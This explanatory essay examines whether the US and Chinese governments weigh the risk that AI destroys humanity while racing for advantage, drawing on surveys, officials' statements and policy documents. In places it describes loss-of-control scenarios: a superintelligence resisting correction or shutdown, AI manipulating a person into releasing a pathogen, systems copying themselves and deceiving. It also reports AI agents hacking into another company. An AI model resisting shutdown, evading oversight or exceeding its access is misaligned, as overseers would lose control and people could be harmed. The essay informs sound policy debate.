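# Whether governments pursuing AI for national advantage weigh the risk that it could destroy humanity

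## What it would mean for a government to weigh the risk

Governments, above all those of the United States and China, pursue advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of economic and military power. Meanwhile, a number of AI researchers, including some who build the most capable systems, have warned that the technology poses an existential risk, meaning that it could destroy humanity or permanently end humanity's power to shape its future. This risk gives governments a reason to slow down, but a government that fears falling behind also has reason to hurry. People disagree about whether policymakers consider the possibility of catastrophe at all, and it is not obvious what would settle the question.

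On 10 September 2026, as President Donald Trump was leaving Dallas, a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He said his concern was that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win, and he put the American lead over China at about a year. The reporter's question followed that week's news that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

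Trump could have given the same answer if he had never thought about extinction, if he had thought about it and dismissed it, or if he privately took the danger seriously but considered losing to China the more pressing worry.

### Why researchers disagree about the danger

The argument that AI could destroy humanity starts from systems that do not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. AI research is intellectual work, so an AGI could help design its successors, and those who are worried expect these successors to surpass humans quickly.

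That would matter less if developers could reliably make a system pursue the goals they intend. So far they cannot, and the field calls this the alignment problem. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a racing game in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting points, and it learned to go round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. That mistake is harmless in a game, but a superintelligence with a badly specified goal would have a reason to resist correction, because nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources. If it resisted successfully, the result would be loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. According to the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety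 Report 2026*, this would require systems that can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts at shutdown.

Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily kill anyone, so people who expect extinction add a further step, often an engineered disease. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggested that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a lethal virus.

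Sceptics dispute the argument on several points. In July 2025 Brookings argued that superintelligence was remote and that AI agents were nowhere near doing research even at the level of an ordinary technician. It based this partly on signs that progress had slowed, and its case now looks weak. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that AI systems had solved mathematical problems open for decades, and that about 700 agents inside OpenAI had hacked into another company over the summer.

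Other objections do not depend on the pace of progress. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building a working pathogen requires getting sequence, temperature and order all correct, and that an attempt would more likely fail. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that the extinction forecast is not falsifiable. She has a point, since its proponents seldom name an observation that would count against it, but a confident forecast that nothing will go wrong is no easier to test in advance.

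Estimates of the risk vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. One version asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given very high figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates by named individuals, from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that the people quoted do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

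Answers also depend on how the question is worded and who is asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the wording of the extinction question in the 2023 survey. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most did not name an existential threat. Tech Brew (2025) noted that 54% in the same survey saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits, though the team asked its questions in the summer of 2024, before much of the recent progress. The two surveys can be reconciled, since a researcher can put 5% on extinction and still worry most about something likelier. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a much higher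 mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, but that probably reflects who attends such events more than the risk itself.

More recent forecasts tie the danger to the speed of development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 panel survey on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period, a lower bar than extinction. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid. In written comments, forecasters of all persuasions agreed that speed raises the risk because it leaves society and policy less time to adapt. If they are right, a government that speeds up AI development also increases the risk it has to estimate.

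Officials have no authoritative estimate of the risk to consult. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that nobody knows how to estimate it. A minister can find a respectable scientist to support nearly any number, so it would be a mistake to judge whether a government has considered the risk by whether its estimate is right.

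### Five positions

In the sense that matters for this dispute, a government weighs the risk if it takes some estimate of the risk into account in its decisions and would act differently if that estimate were high enough. It may weigh the risk and carry on as before. It may also weigh the risk badly, by using a poor estimate or caring too little about the result.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, tried to observe something like this in individuals. They asked more than 100 American national security practitioners how likely they thought catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept. A majority put the risk at or above their own limit. But a government also needs to know how much its own restraint would reduce the risk, which this comparison leaves out. Someone who thinks the risk is far too high may still favour continuing if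 stopping would not lower it.

A simple rule brings the parts together. Suppose that by holding back a government lowers the chance of catastrophe by an amount *d* and raises the chance that its rival wins by an amount *r*. Let *C* stand for how bad the catastrophe would be and *L* for how bad it would be to lose. Restraint is then worth its price when

*d* × *C* > *r* × *L*.

Suppose a government believes that racing carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that restraint would raise its rival's chance of victory by 30 percentage points. If restraint would halve the risk, to 5%, it is worthwhile as long as extinction is more than six times as bad as defeat. If restraint would only reduce the risk to 9.5%, extinction has to be more than sixty times as bad. If restraint would have no effect on the risk, it is not worthwhile, however bad extinction would be.

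Real governments do not sit down with this inequality, but it helps to separate five positions that they may hold.

1. The government has not considered the risk. Nobody with the power to decide has formed a view, and the danger plays no part in the decision.
2. It judges the risk negligible. Officials have heard the argument and side with the sceptics. Restraint cannot remove more risk than there is, so a tiny risk makes *d* tiny as well. Brookings thought in 2025 that policymakers were inclined to dismiss the concern as overblown and speculative.
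3. It accepts the risk but thinks a rival's victory worse. This need not mean that officials would prefer extinction to foreign domination. They may simply think defeat much more likely, as in the example above. They may also expect the rival to be the more careless developer, in which case winning looks to them like the safer course.
4. It accepts the risk but thinks its own restraint would change nothing. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a Treasury official said, in a remark that appears in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Taken at its word, this is a claim about *d* and leaves open how large the danger is.
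5. It accepts the risk and changes its conduct. It might slow development, require tests before release, pay for safety research or seek an agreement with its rival. The change can be large or small.

In an AI race, each side speeds up because it fears the other will reach powerful AI first. A government has no reason to stay out if it thinks the risk is negligible, fears a rival's victory above all, or believes its own restraint would be futile. Governments with these different views may look the same from outside, because they all pay for computing power, resist binding limits and talk about winning. A government that has never considered the risk does the same. Racing is therefore evidence that a government has not seriously changed its conduct, but it shows very little else and does not prove that the government ignored the risk.

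Governments in these positions should respond differently when circumstances change. Persuasive new evidence of danger should move a government that had judged the risk negligible, but have much less effect on one that thinks restraint is futile. A government that thinks restraint is futile should be interested in an agreement that binds both sides and that each can check, because restraint would then have an effect. If it refuses even to discuss one, observers have some reason to doubt that futility was its real objection, although it might honestly believe that no inspection could work. A government whose main fear is a rival's victory should become more willing to slow down as its lead grows. If nobody in a government has considered the risk, new evidence may have no effect until someone brings it to the people in charge.

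Restrictions on AI do not necessarily show that a government is weighing the risk to humanity, because it can impose them for reasons unrelated to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the United States used an export-control order on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. An official might issue such an order out of worry about catastrophe, or only to keep a valuable capability from competitors.

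### Who "the government" is

A government includes presidents, ministries, armed forces and legislatures, which may disagree about the risk. According to Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026), Trump said three days after the exchange in Dallas that critics of AI were raising "things that won't happen", which sounds like a judgement that the risk is negligible. The Treasury official's remark relied instead on the claim that China would not stop. The Pentagon had warned earlier in the year of risks from Anthropic's model, according to the same report. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules, though one senator's bill does not establish the view of the whole legislature.

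A survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also suggests a divided state. Respondents would not prioritise highly autonomous general-purpose systems, and they already leaned towards caution over speed. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the survey, and the sample included technical experts as well as policymakers and military planners. Even so, the results suggest that people close to national security can judge the risk unacceptable while the state carries on, a gap the report's foreword also describes. Whose opinion prevails depends on who has authority over the decision, and that can change with an election or a dismissal.

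### What different kinds of evidence can reveal

Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are always aimed at an audience. A president who feared extinction might deny it to avoid alarming investors or encouraging Beijing, and one who did not fear it might profess concern to please allies. Public statements do show which reasons a leader is willing to defend.

Spending and signed agreements are harder to fake because a government has to give something up for them, but the motives behind them can be mixed. A government may fund a laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous abilities to prevent catastrophe, to protect banks from hackers or to learn what a rival's systems can do, and the budget line looks the same in each case.

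Archives from earlier weapons races have opened, so historians can compare what officials wrote in private with what they told the public, which no current evidence allows. But those officials faced other technologies and dangers, and their successors may not reason the same way.

Researchers use formal models, mostly from game theory, to derive what rational governments would do, given assumptions about what those governments want and know. A model can show that a reason for racing is coherent, or that it no longer holds once a catastrophe becomes likely enough, but it cannot show that any actual government reasons that way. In experiments and simulation games, researchers watch real people choose, but the players usually stand in for the officials who would decide, and they face no comparable consequences if they choose badly.

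Several leaders of AI companies have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet they continue to build it. This shows that a person can believe in the danger and still take part in a race. Governments may have quite different reasons for continuing, however, because they command armies and can sign treaties, while companies answer to investors and can leave the market.

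## What American leaders have said about the danger and the race

American leaders have defended the pursuit of AI with two different arguments, and some have used both. One is that the danger to humanity is not real, and the other is that losing to China would be worse.

### From Biden's executive order to the Pentagon's AI strategy

Joe Biden's administration treated loss of control over AI as a risk the government should prepare for. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it listed the ability to evade human control through deception among the capabilities that make a model dangerous. That same week, Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that AI-designed bioweapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks could endanger humanity's existence. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, the administration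 asked a government institute to test leading models for abilities such as acting maliciously without human direction, but also warned that the United States would lose ground to competitors if it moved too slowly. This was the fifth position, accepting the risk and changing conduct, although the change was modest because companies had to report and could volunteer for tests but did not have to slow down.

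Trump repealed the order in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told heads of state and company chiefs at an AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", according to webjosh's *Excessive regulation could ‘kill’ AI industry, JD Vance tells government leaders*. He spoke instead about opportunity. He mentioned risk in a commercial sense, warning that a new industrial revolution would never arrive if overregulation stopped innovators from "taking the risks necessary to advance the ball", as Value the Markets' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* reports. PBS reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the same summit that AI "has to be safe".

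The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China, France, India and dozens of others signed. A White House official told Tri States Public Radio (2025) that signing would be "inappropriate" before Trump had his own AI plan. The declaration concerned inclusive and sustainable AI, so the refusal is little evidence of what either government thought about extinction. Vance's speech neither denied the danger nor compared it with anything, so it doesn't show whether he had never considered the danger (the first position) or had considered and dismissed it (the second).

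Vice President Vance was more forthcoming in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. He said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between American and Chinese developers can end with AI systems taking over. Douthat asked whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might carry on, which could leave Americans living under AI controlled from Beijing. His answer is closest to the third position, because he feared that a pause would let China win. It also partly fits the fourth, because a pause that China ignored might not prevent the catastrophe. He did not call the danger imaginary, and his objection would be much weaker if Washington could check that China had paused too.

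The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan acknowledged that developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work internally. It recommended research on interpreting and controlling these systems, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable ones. It also recommended testing whether models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction. These recommendations were a small change in conduct in response to danger, and they made the plan more cautious than most of the administration's record. But the dangers it addressed were unreliability and misuse by enemies, and its case for winning the race did not include the risk of extinction.

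The Pentagon made the most direct comparison of the dangers. On 9 January 2026 the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI and data, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wanted the department to recognise that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

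It would be a mistake to quote this sentence as proof that the Pentagon has accepted the risk of human extinction. Read alone, it looks like a clear example of the third position, with a cabinet member conceding that AI may not do what people intend and choosing speed anyway. But the rest of the memorandum supports a narrower reading. Hegseth never defined alignment or mentioned loss of control. He was writing about how fast the armed forces could adopt models that private companies had already built, and he wanted the newest ones in military hands within 30 days of their public release. In that setting, "imperfect alignment" could mean a model that misreads an order, invents a fact or refuses a lawful request. Those failures can kill people, especially since one of the seven projects he launched would use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of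 steps that ends in a strike, but they are still far short of human extinction.

Nothing in the public text of Hegseth's memorandum would lead the department to favour caution if its judgement about speed and misalignment proved wrong. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment, along with measures of how much people use the systems, how they affect missions and how "objective" the models are. He did not ask for a measure of how often a system acts against its operators' intentions, or name a level of misalignment at which deployment should slow. He counted testing and certification among the possible "blockers", set up a board that could waive any requirement not fixed by statute, and told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". The memorandum also has a classified annex, so the department may handle the question differently in secret.

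By the summer Vance had become more dismissive. On a podcast on 18 June 2026, the host, Steven Bartlett, mentioned the dystopian language that heads of AI companies use and asked whether Vance was scared of mass unemployment. Vance replied that the companies have an incentive to sound dystopian because "it's like a form of viral marketing", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026). In his view, people who fear a product assume that it works. He worried instead that AI would make rich people much richer and that governments and companies would use it for surveillance. He also distrusted a scoring system run on an algorithm "that nobody actually understands".

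The answer fits the second position, though imperfectly, because Bartlett had asked about jobs, not survival. Companies may well profit from frightening talk, as Vance suspects, but that affects how much weight to give their testimony, not how great the danger is. Some of the warnings also come from people who have resigned and no longer have a product to sell.

### September 2026

Trump stated the second position plainly in Dallas on 10 September, when he said he had no concerns about extinction. He then turned to the danger of not winning, but with no concerns about extinction, he had nothing to weigh that danger against. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that Trump next mentioned that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington within two weeks, and talked about the state dinner instead of an accord on AI.

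Trump put the American lead at a year, which he told reporters is "considered a lot", as Mason recorded. If the estimate is right, the United States could give up several months for safety and still be ahead, and a government that mainly feared a Chinese victory would at least have to consider doing so. Trump presented the lead as good news and did not treat it as time the country could use for safety. A defender might answer that a few months could be decisive once AI systems start to improve themselves. But that answer relies on the same rapid self-improvement that leads researchers to expect loss of control, so an official who gives it can hardly dismiss the danger as a fantasy.

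On the day of the Dallas exchange, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a conference in Washington that the administration was balancing innovation with responsibility, by which he meant keeping the technology away from adversaries. He did not directly address the agents that had broken loose over the summer, according to Sanger and Volz. David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI and remained influential, told Fox News that Coxon's warnings were part of a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public" into accepting regulation.

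The arguments about China were blunter in Congress. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports several from those days. A group of Democrats had asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess so that members could pass safeguards. Johnson answered that rushing rules into law would mean losing the race to China, which he called "a threat to every single American". He objected to haste but didn't say how large the danger from AI might be. His words fit the third position, although an official who thought the danger negligible could have used them too.

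Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". He was joking, but the remark contains a serious argument that killer robots will exist whatever the United States does, so it is better for America to own them. This is reasonable for weapons that obey their owners, and most Americans would presumably agree with him. The argument fails for systems that have escaped human control, because they would endanger Americans and everyone else no matter which country built them.

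On the Monday after Dallas, Trump wrote on his social network that the warnings were a "sick conspiracy" and that only China was happy about them, and ended with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In mid-September he called Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, who put him on speaker in front of an audience in Los Angeles. Trump told them that robots and AI would not be taking over and said, "The whole thing is a hoax." Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* adds that he accused critics of playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to happen, possibly including China.

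Most of the headlines left out a qualification Trump made on that call. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, he also said that "we have to be careful" and "do things prudently", though this did not mean stopping an industry. It is unclear what he wanted to be careful about if he thought the danger was a hoax. He may have had other harms in mind, or he may have been offering reassurance out of habit, as politicians do.

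Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that on 21 September Trump made a different argument, likening the warnings to earlier predictions of doom that had not come true. Failed predictions are a fair reason to trust a forecaster less, but they are weaker evidence about extinction than they seem, because anyone alive to check past predictions of it will find only false alarms, whether the danger they face is large or small.

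Many legislators had barely thought about the matter. Lawmakers and aides in both parties told Sanger and Volz that until that month, many members had noticed AI mainly because of public anger at the construction of data centres. No single committee covers AI, which affects jobs, the military and much else. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who sits on several subcommittees concerned with AI, said that colleagues struggled to keep up with the technology and needed regular education in it. This inattention is the best evidence in the American record for the first position, that the government has not considered the risk. Coxon's resignation brought the matter to legislators' attention, and Democrats and some Republicans then made many proposals to investigate AI companies and the pace of their work. Gottheimer called the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another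 company, Hugging Face, "a real warning sign". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that employees of both leading companies were also asking for a slowdown the week these proposals were made.

Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave CBS News a more charitable account of the government as a whole. She said it considers AI risky, but its main concern about China is technological competition. That would put Washington in the third position. Her account fits Vance in 2025 well enough, but it poorly fits a president who had just called the warnings a conspiracy.

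### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026), and Trump's tone softened. Douthat, who had asked Vance about a pause eighteen months earlier, interviewed Trump for *60 Minutes* at the White House on 6 November. According to SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc*, Douthat mentioned that heads of AI companies themselves speak of a 10% chance that their creation will destroy humanity, and Trump replied that China would have AI in any case.

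It is unclear whether Trump or his interviewer, Douthat, said that the race with China "makes it worth the risk". Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) prints the words as Trump's, which would mean that he accepted the danger. They were more probably part of a question from Douthat. Financial Express describes the interviewer asking whether America should accept the risks in order to beat Beijing, and Douthat's next words, "Or you just think the risk is not real?", read like the second half of that question. If so, Douthat was asking whether beating China justified the risk or whether Trump thought the risk was not real, and Trump came close to denying it, saying it was "not nearly as real" as people make out.

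Trump also said that the risk "can be managed", and that the Justice Department was managing it. According to him, a man at one of the big AI companies had been doing "something bad", and changed everything after officials told him to get ready for jail. Trump would not name the man, and SMARTmania notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the story. Even if it is accurate, and the threat of prosecution usefully makes executives more careful, that threat cannot deter an AI system that has escaped their control.

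In one conversation Trump argued that the danger was exaggerated, that his government had it under control and that China would go ahead regardless. A person could sincerely and consistently believe all three claims, but any one would be enough to justify carrying on, so it is difficult to tell which of them motivates him, or whether he would change course if one were disproved. Trump also told Douthat that he did not mind guardrails, and that he would work with Democrats on them as long as the United States did not end up in "a deep second position". In September he had called the warnings a hoax. He may have reconsidered, or he may have been adjusting to the Congress he would face in January.

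By then his advisers were working on a smaller version of the danger he had dismissed. In November members of his AI task force met to discuss how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report cyberattacks carried out with AI. IBTimes UK reports that the task force's vice-chair, Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the defence department, described progress on standards under which developers would report safety incidents. The administration announced no mandatory rules. The meeting shows that part of the government no longer treats AI systems that act outside human control as science fiction. It does not show that officials privately disagree with the president, since they can prepare for rogue agents that break into computer networks without believing that such agents will ever threaten humanity.

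On 19 November Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that countries should watch AI's risks but avoid rules that would hold the technology back. He expected its effects to be overwhelmingly good. Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reported that he also declared that the United States opposes all "globalist" regulation and every attempt to restrict superintelligence. Yet his argument that China would have AI anyway should make him interested in rules that bind China too. Trump could reply that he objects to international bodies, not to a bargain between two governments, and his administration had agreed in September to hold a dialogue with Beijing on the subject. Still, a promise to oppose every restriction on superintelligence is hard to reconcile with the view that restraint would be desirable if it were mutual.

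### The administration's case

American leaders have made the case for pressing on with AI development in pieces, over nearly two years of speeches and interviews. Put together, the case is stronger than the slogans suggest, and it is roughly as follows.

Some American leaders argue that advanced AI is coming whatever Washington decides, because China wants it too. Trump told Douthat that Xi is "all-in", and that if America went without the technology, "China's going to have it", leaving the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage". On this view, the disadvantage would be mainly military. Vance told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that dominance in AI is critical to defence, and used muskets to illustrate what falling behind would mean, in an interview Blaze Media published as *'Full pedal to the metal'*. They also argue that an American pause would make nobody safer, because China would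 build the same systems about a year later and, as Trump sees it, with "no guardrails", so the delay would only leave the technology to a reckless developer instead of a careful one.

The benefits of going ahead are also large and comparatively certain. In Shenzhen Trump described AI as the biggest technological change since the industrial revolution and a spur to growth, and he told the Los Angeles audience that data centres make people and states wealthy. Warnings of extinction concern systems that nobody has built, and many come from companies that gain attention or favourable rules by issuing them. If harm appears, the government can deal with it under existing law. Trump says that "very brilliant people" are watching every one of the companies. Vance told The Daily Wire that the country must stay competitive with China while preventing AI from harming society, by which he meant harms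 such as pornography, the exploitation of children and the concentration of power in large technology companies.

The administration's position amounts to two claims, that American restraint would barely reduce the chance of catastrophe and that it would greatly increase the chance of a Chinese victory. If both are true, the argument is sound even for someone who fears extinction, so people who call it reckless have to dispute at least one of them. They have reasonable grounds for doubting the first, because the argument assumes that the only alternative to racing is to stop alone and for good. The argument is much weaker against using part of a one-year lead to slow down, and it has almost no force against a slowdown that both countries could verify. The comparison between a careful America and a reckless China also depends on how careful America is, which is awkward for the administration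 because its defence secretary has listed testing among the obstacles.

Sanger and Volz cited what became known as the "1 percent doctrine", which Vice President Dick Cheney adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required the government to act on even a remote chance that terrorists would obtain a nuclear weapon, because the consequences would be so terrible. They observed that Hubinger's estimate for AI is at least ten times higher. The precedent shows that Washington can take a small probability seriously, but it does not settle what to do about AI. Vance could apply the same doctrine to the chance of living under Chinese rule, and the doctrine gives no guidance when avoiding one catastrophe makes another more likely.

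### What officials may think in private

Trump made these statements while he had elections to fight, a summit with Xi to prepare and an economy in which AI investment plays a large part. His tone shifted after the midterms, which shows how closely his words can follow his circumstances. But his denials were consistent, and from September to November he never conceded in public that the danger might be as large as the warnings claim, even when an interviewer gave him the chance to call it a risk worth taking.

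The silence of Trump's subordinates is harder to interpret. The White House would not make its main AI policymakers available to Sanger and Volz, but former officials told them that some people in the administration see a need to do more about safety and do not want to cross the president. "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president," said Michael Garcia, who was associate chief of policy at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until June 2026. He said that when technology executives hear of a possible new policy, they call Trump to complain, and the policy is then changed or dropped. Garcia worked at an agency that defends computer networks and left before the events of the summer, so he cannot say what the president's closest advisers think about extinction. But he was well placed to see what happened to security proposals, and his account is a good reason not to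 assume that every quiet official doubts the danger.

It also suggests that Trump's statements both reveal his opinion and influence what officials tell him. Officials listen to the president to learn which subjects are worth raising, and one who hears him call the danger a hoax may decide not to send him a memorandum about it. Warnings that could change his mind would then be less likely to reach him, and a government whose president initially judged the risk negligible could, in practice, end up not considering it at all.

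## What China and other governments have said

Chinese leaders have publicly acknowledged that AI could escape human control, but they have refused to slow its development. Trump denied the danger, which gave him an obvious reason to carry on. People who study China disagree about why its government carries on despite admitting the danger.

### Chinese warnings about loss of control

The Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, has held two study sessions on AI. At the first, in October 2018, Xi Jinping called faster development of AI an important way to gain the initiative in global technological competition, according to UDN's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026). At the second, in April 2025, he called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* reports that he also admitted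 shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies. Catching up was therefore official policy years before Xi gave any known warning that AI might get out of control.

The most frank official account of the danger came from China's cyberspace regulator, which updates its AI Safety Governance Framework every year. In the 2025 edition, the regulator wrote that AI might one day make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself and become self-aware. Such a system might seek power and "pose risks of competing with humanity for control" (quoted in Mint, 2026). This is close to the argument of the researchers who expect loss of control, and it goes further than the Trump administration's AI plan, which dealt with unreliable systems and misuse. In the next edition, published on 14 September 2026, the regulator added that AI was already becoming more able to carry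 out tasks for people, interact with the physical world and deceive.

At least one part of the Chinese state has therefore considered the danger, which counts against the first position, that nobody in government has thought about it. But a regulator can describe a catastrophe without influencing its superiors' decisions, so the statements of senior leaders matter more.

Premier Li Qiang, China's second most senior leader, raised the subject with business leaders at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian on 24 June 2026. According to AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026), he spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and said that there could be serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace. CBS News attributes a June warning about loss of control to Xi, but it may have confused him with Li. Rebecca Arcesati of the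 Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically came in July. In January, Xi had given the Politburo a similar warning about future technologies in general.

In a speech to Chinese scientists and officials on 8 July, Xi set out six tasks, the last of which concerned ethics and security. He said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more apparent, according to the translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes his tone as having moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That is a lot to conclude from one phrase, which implies benefits as well as harms. In the Chinese text, printed in Hubei Daily (2026), Xi applied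 it to frontier technologies as a group, with AI as his example. He spent most of the speech on how to make China a leading power in science and technology by 2035.

Xi was more explicit nine days later in his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which China Daily published in full in English (Xi, 2026). He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would remain "always under human control". He also said that governments must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control".

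Xi may not have meant by "controllable" and "loss of control" what AI safety researchers mean. Arcesati explains that the Chinese term for "controllable" (可控) has long been common in AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is narrower, and she thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, which might mean that he worries about flaws in the design of the models themselves. But an essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before had treated human control much more broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power in the age of AI.

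Xinhua, the state news agency, published a commentary on the speech that suggests an even milder interpretation. In *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), its reporters wrote that China was working to stop AI from slipping out of control and turning against human welfare. But their examples of what could happen if people looked only at AI's benefits were biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data. A government can deal with all of those without slowing research on more powerful systems.

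### The refusal to slow down

In Shanghai, Xi said he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". Explaining his reasoning, Xinhua's reporters wrote that keeping AI controllable was not meant to shackle its development, because speed and stability support each other. This is sensible for many products, since people are more willing to use a system they trust. It is less convincing for the risk of losing control of AI, because developers who move quickly have less time to find out how a system behaves before they build a stronger one. A government may have to give up some speed to remain safe, and neither Xi nor Xinhua explained what China would do then.

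Xi's second argument, about fairness, was that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Mint interprets this as a criticism of the American ban on exporting the most advanced chips to China. Xinhua claimed that artificial technical barriers would increase risk, but did not explain how. Chip restrictions might make China less willing to cooperate on safety, but they might also slow the development of dangerous systems there.

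The two governments' disagreement sharpened in September. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. The next day, Chinese state media published an article on AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen named six main risks, including a threat to China's political regime.

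Most of the risks Chen described come from foreign adversaries. According to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*, he worried about forged videos of senior officials, cheaper cyberattacks and large-scale espionage. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new dangers, and cited the American and Israeli war with Iran to show how AI was changing combat. He also called AI the main area of global technological competition and said that China had to become independent in key technologies, including advanced chips. Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, which draws on AFP, adds that he did not mention existential risk or any need to slow down.

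Chen's omission matters because the two kinds of danger call for opposite responses. If the danger is that an enemy has better AI, the natural response is to catch up. Loss of control threatens every country, whoever causes it, and a country that catches up may only add another source of the risk. A security minister can therefore call AI gravely dangerous and mean that China needs more of it. The government had already responded this way earlier in the year, when Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically. Alarmed officials in Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it, Mint reports. In August the company Z.AI said it had done so.

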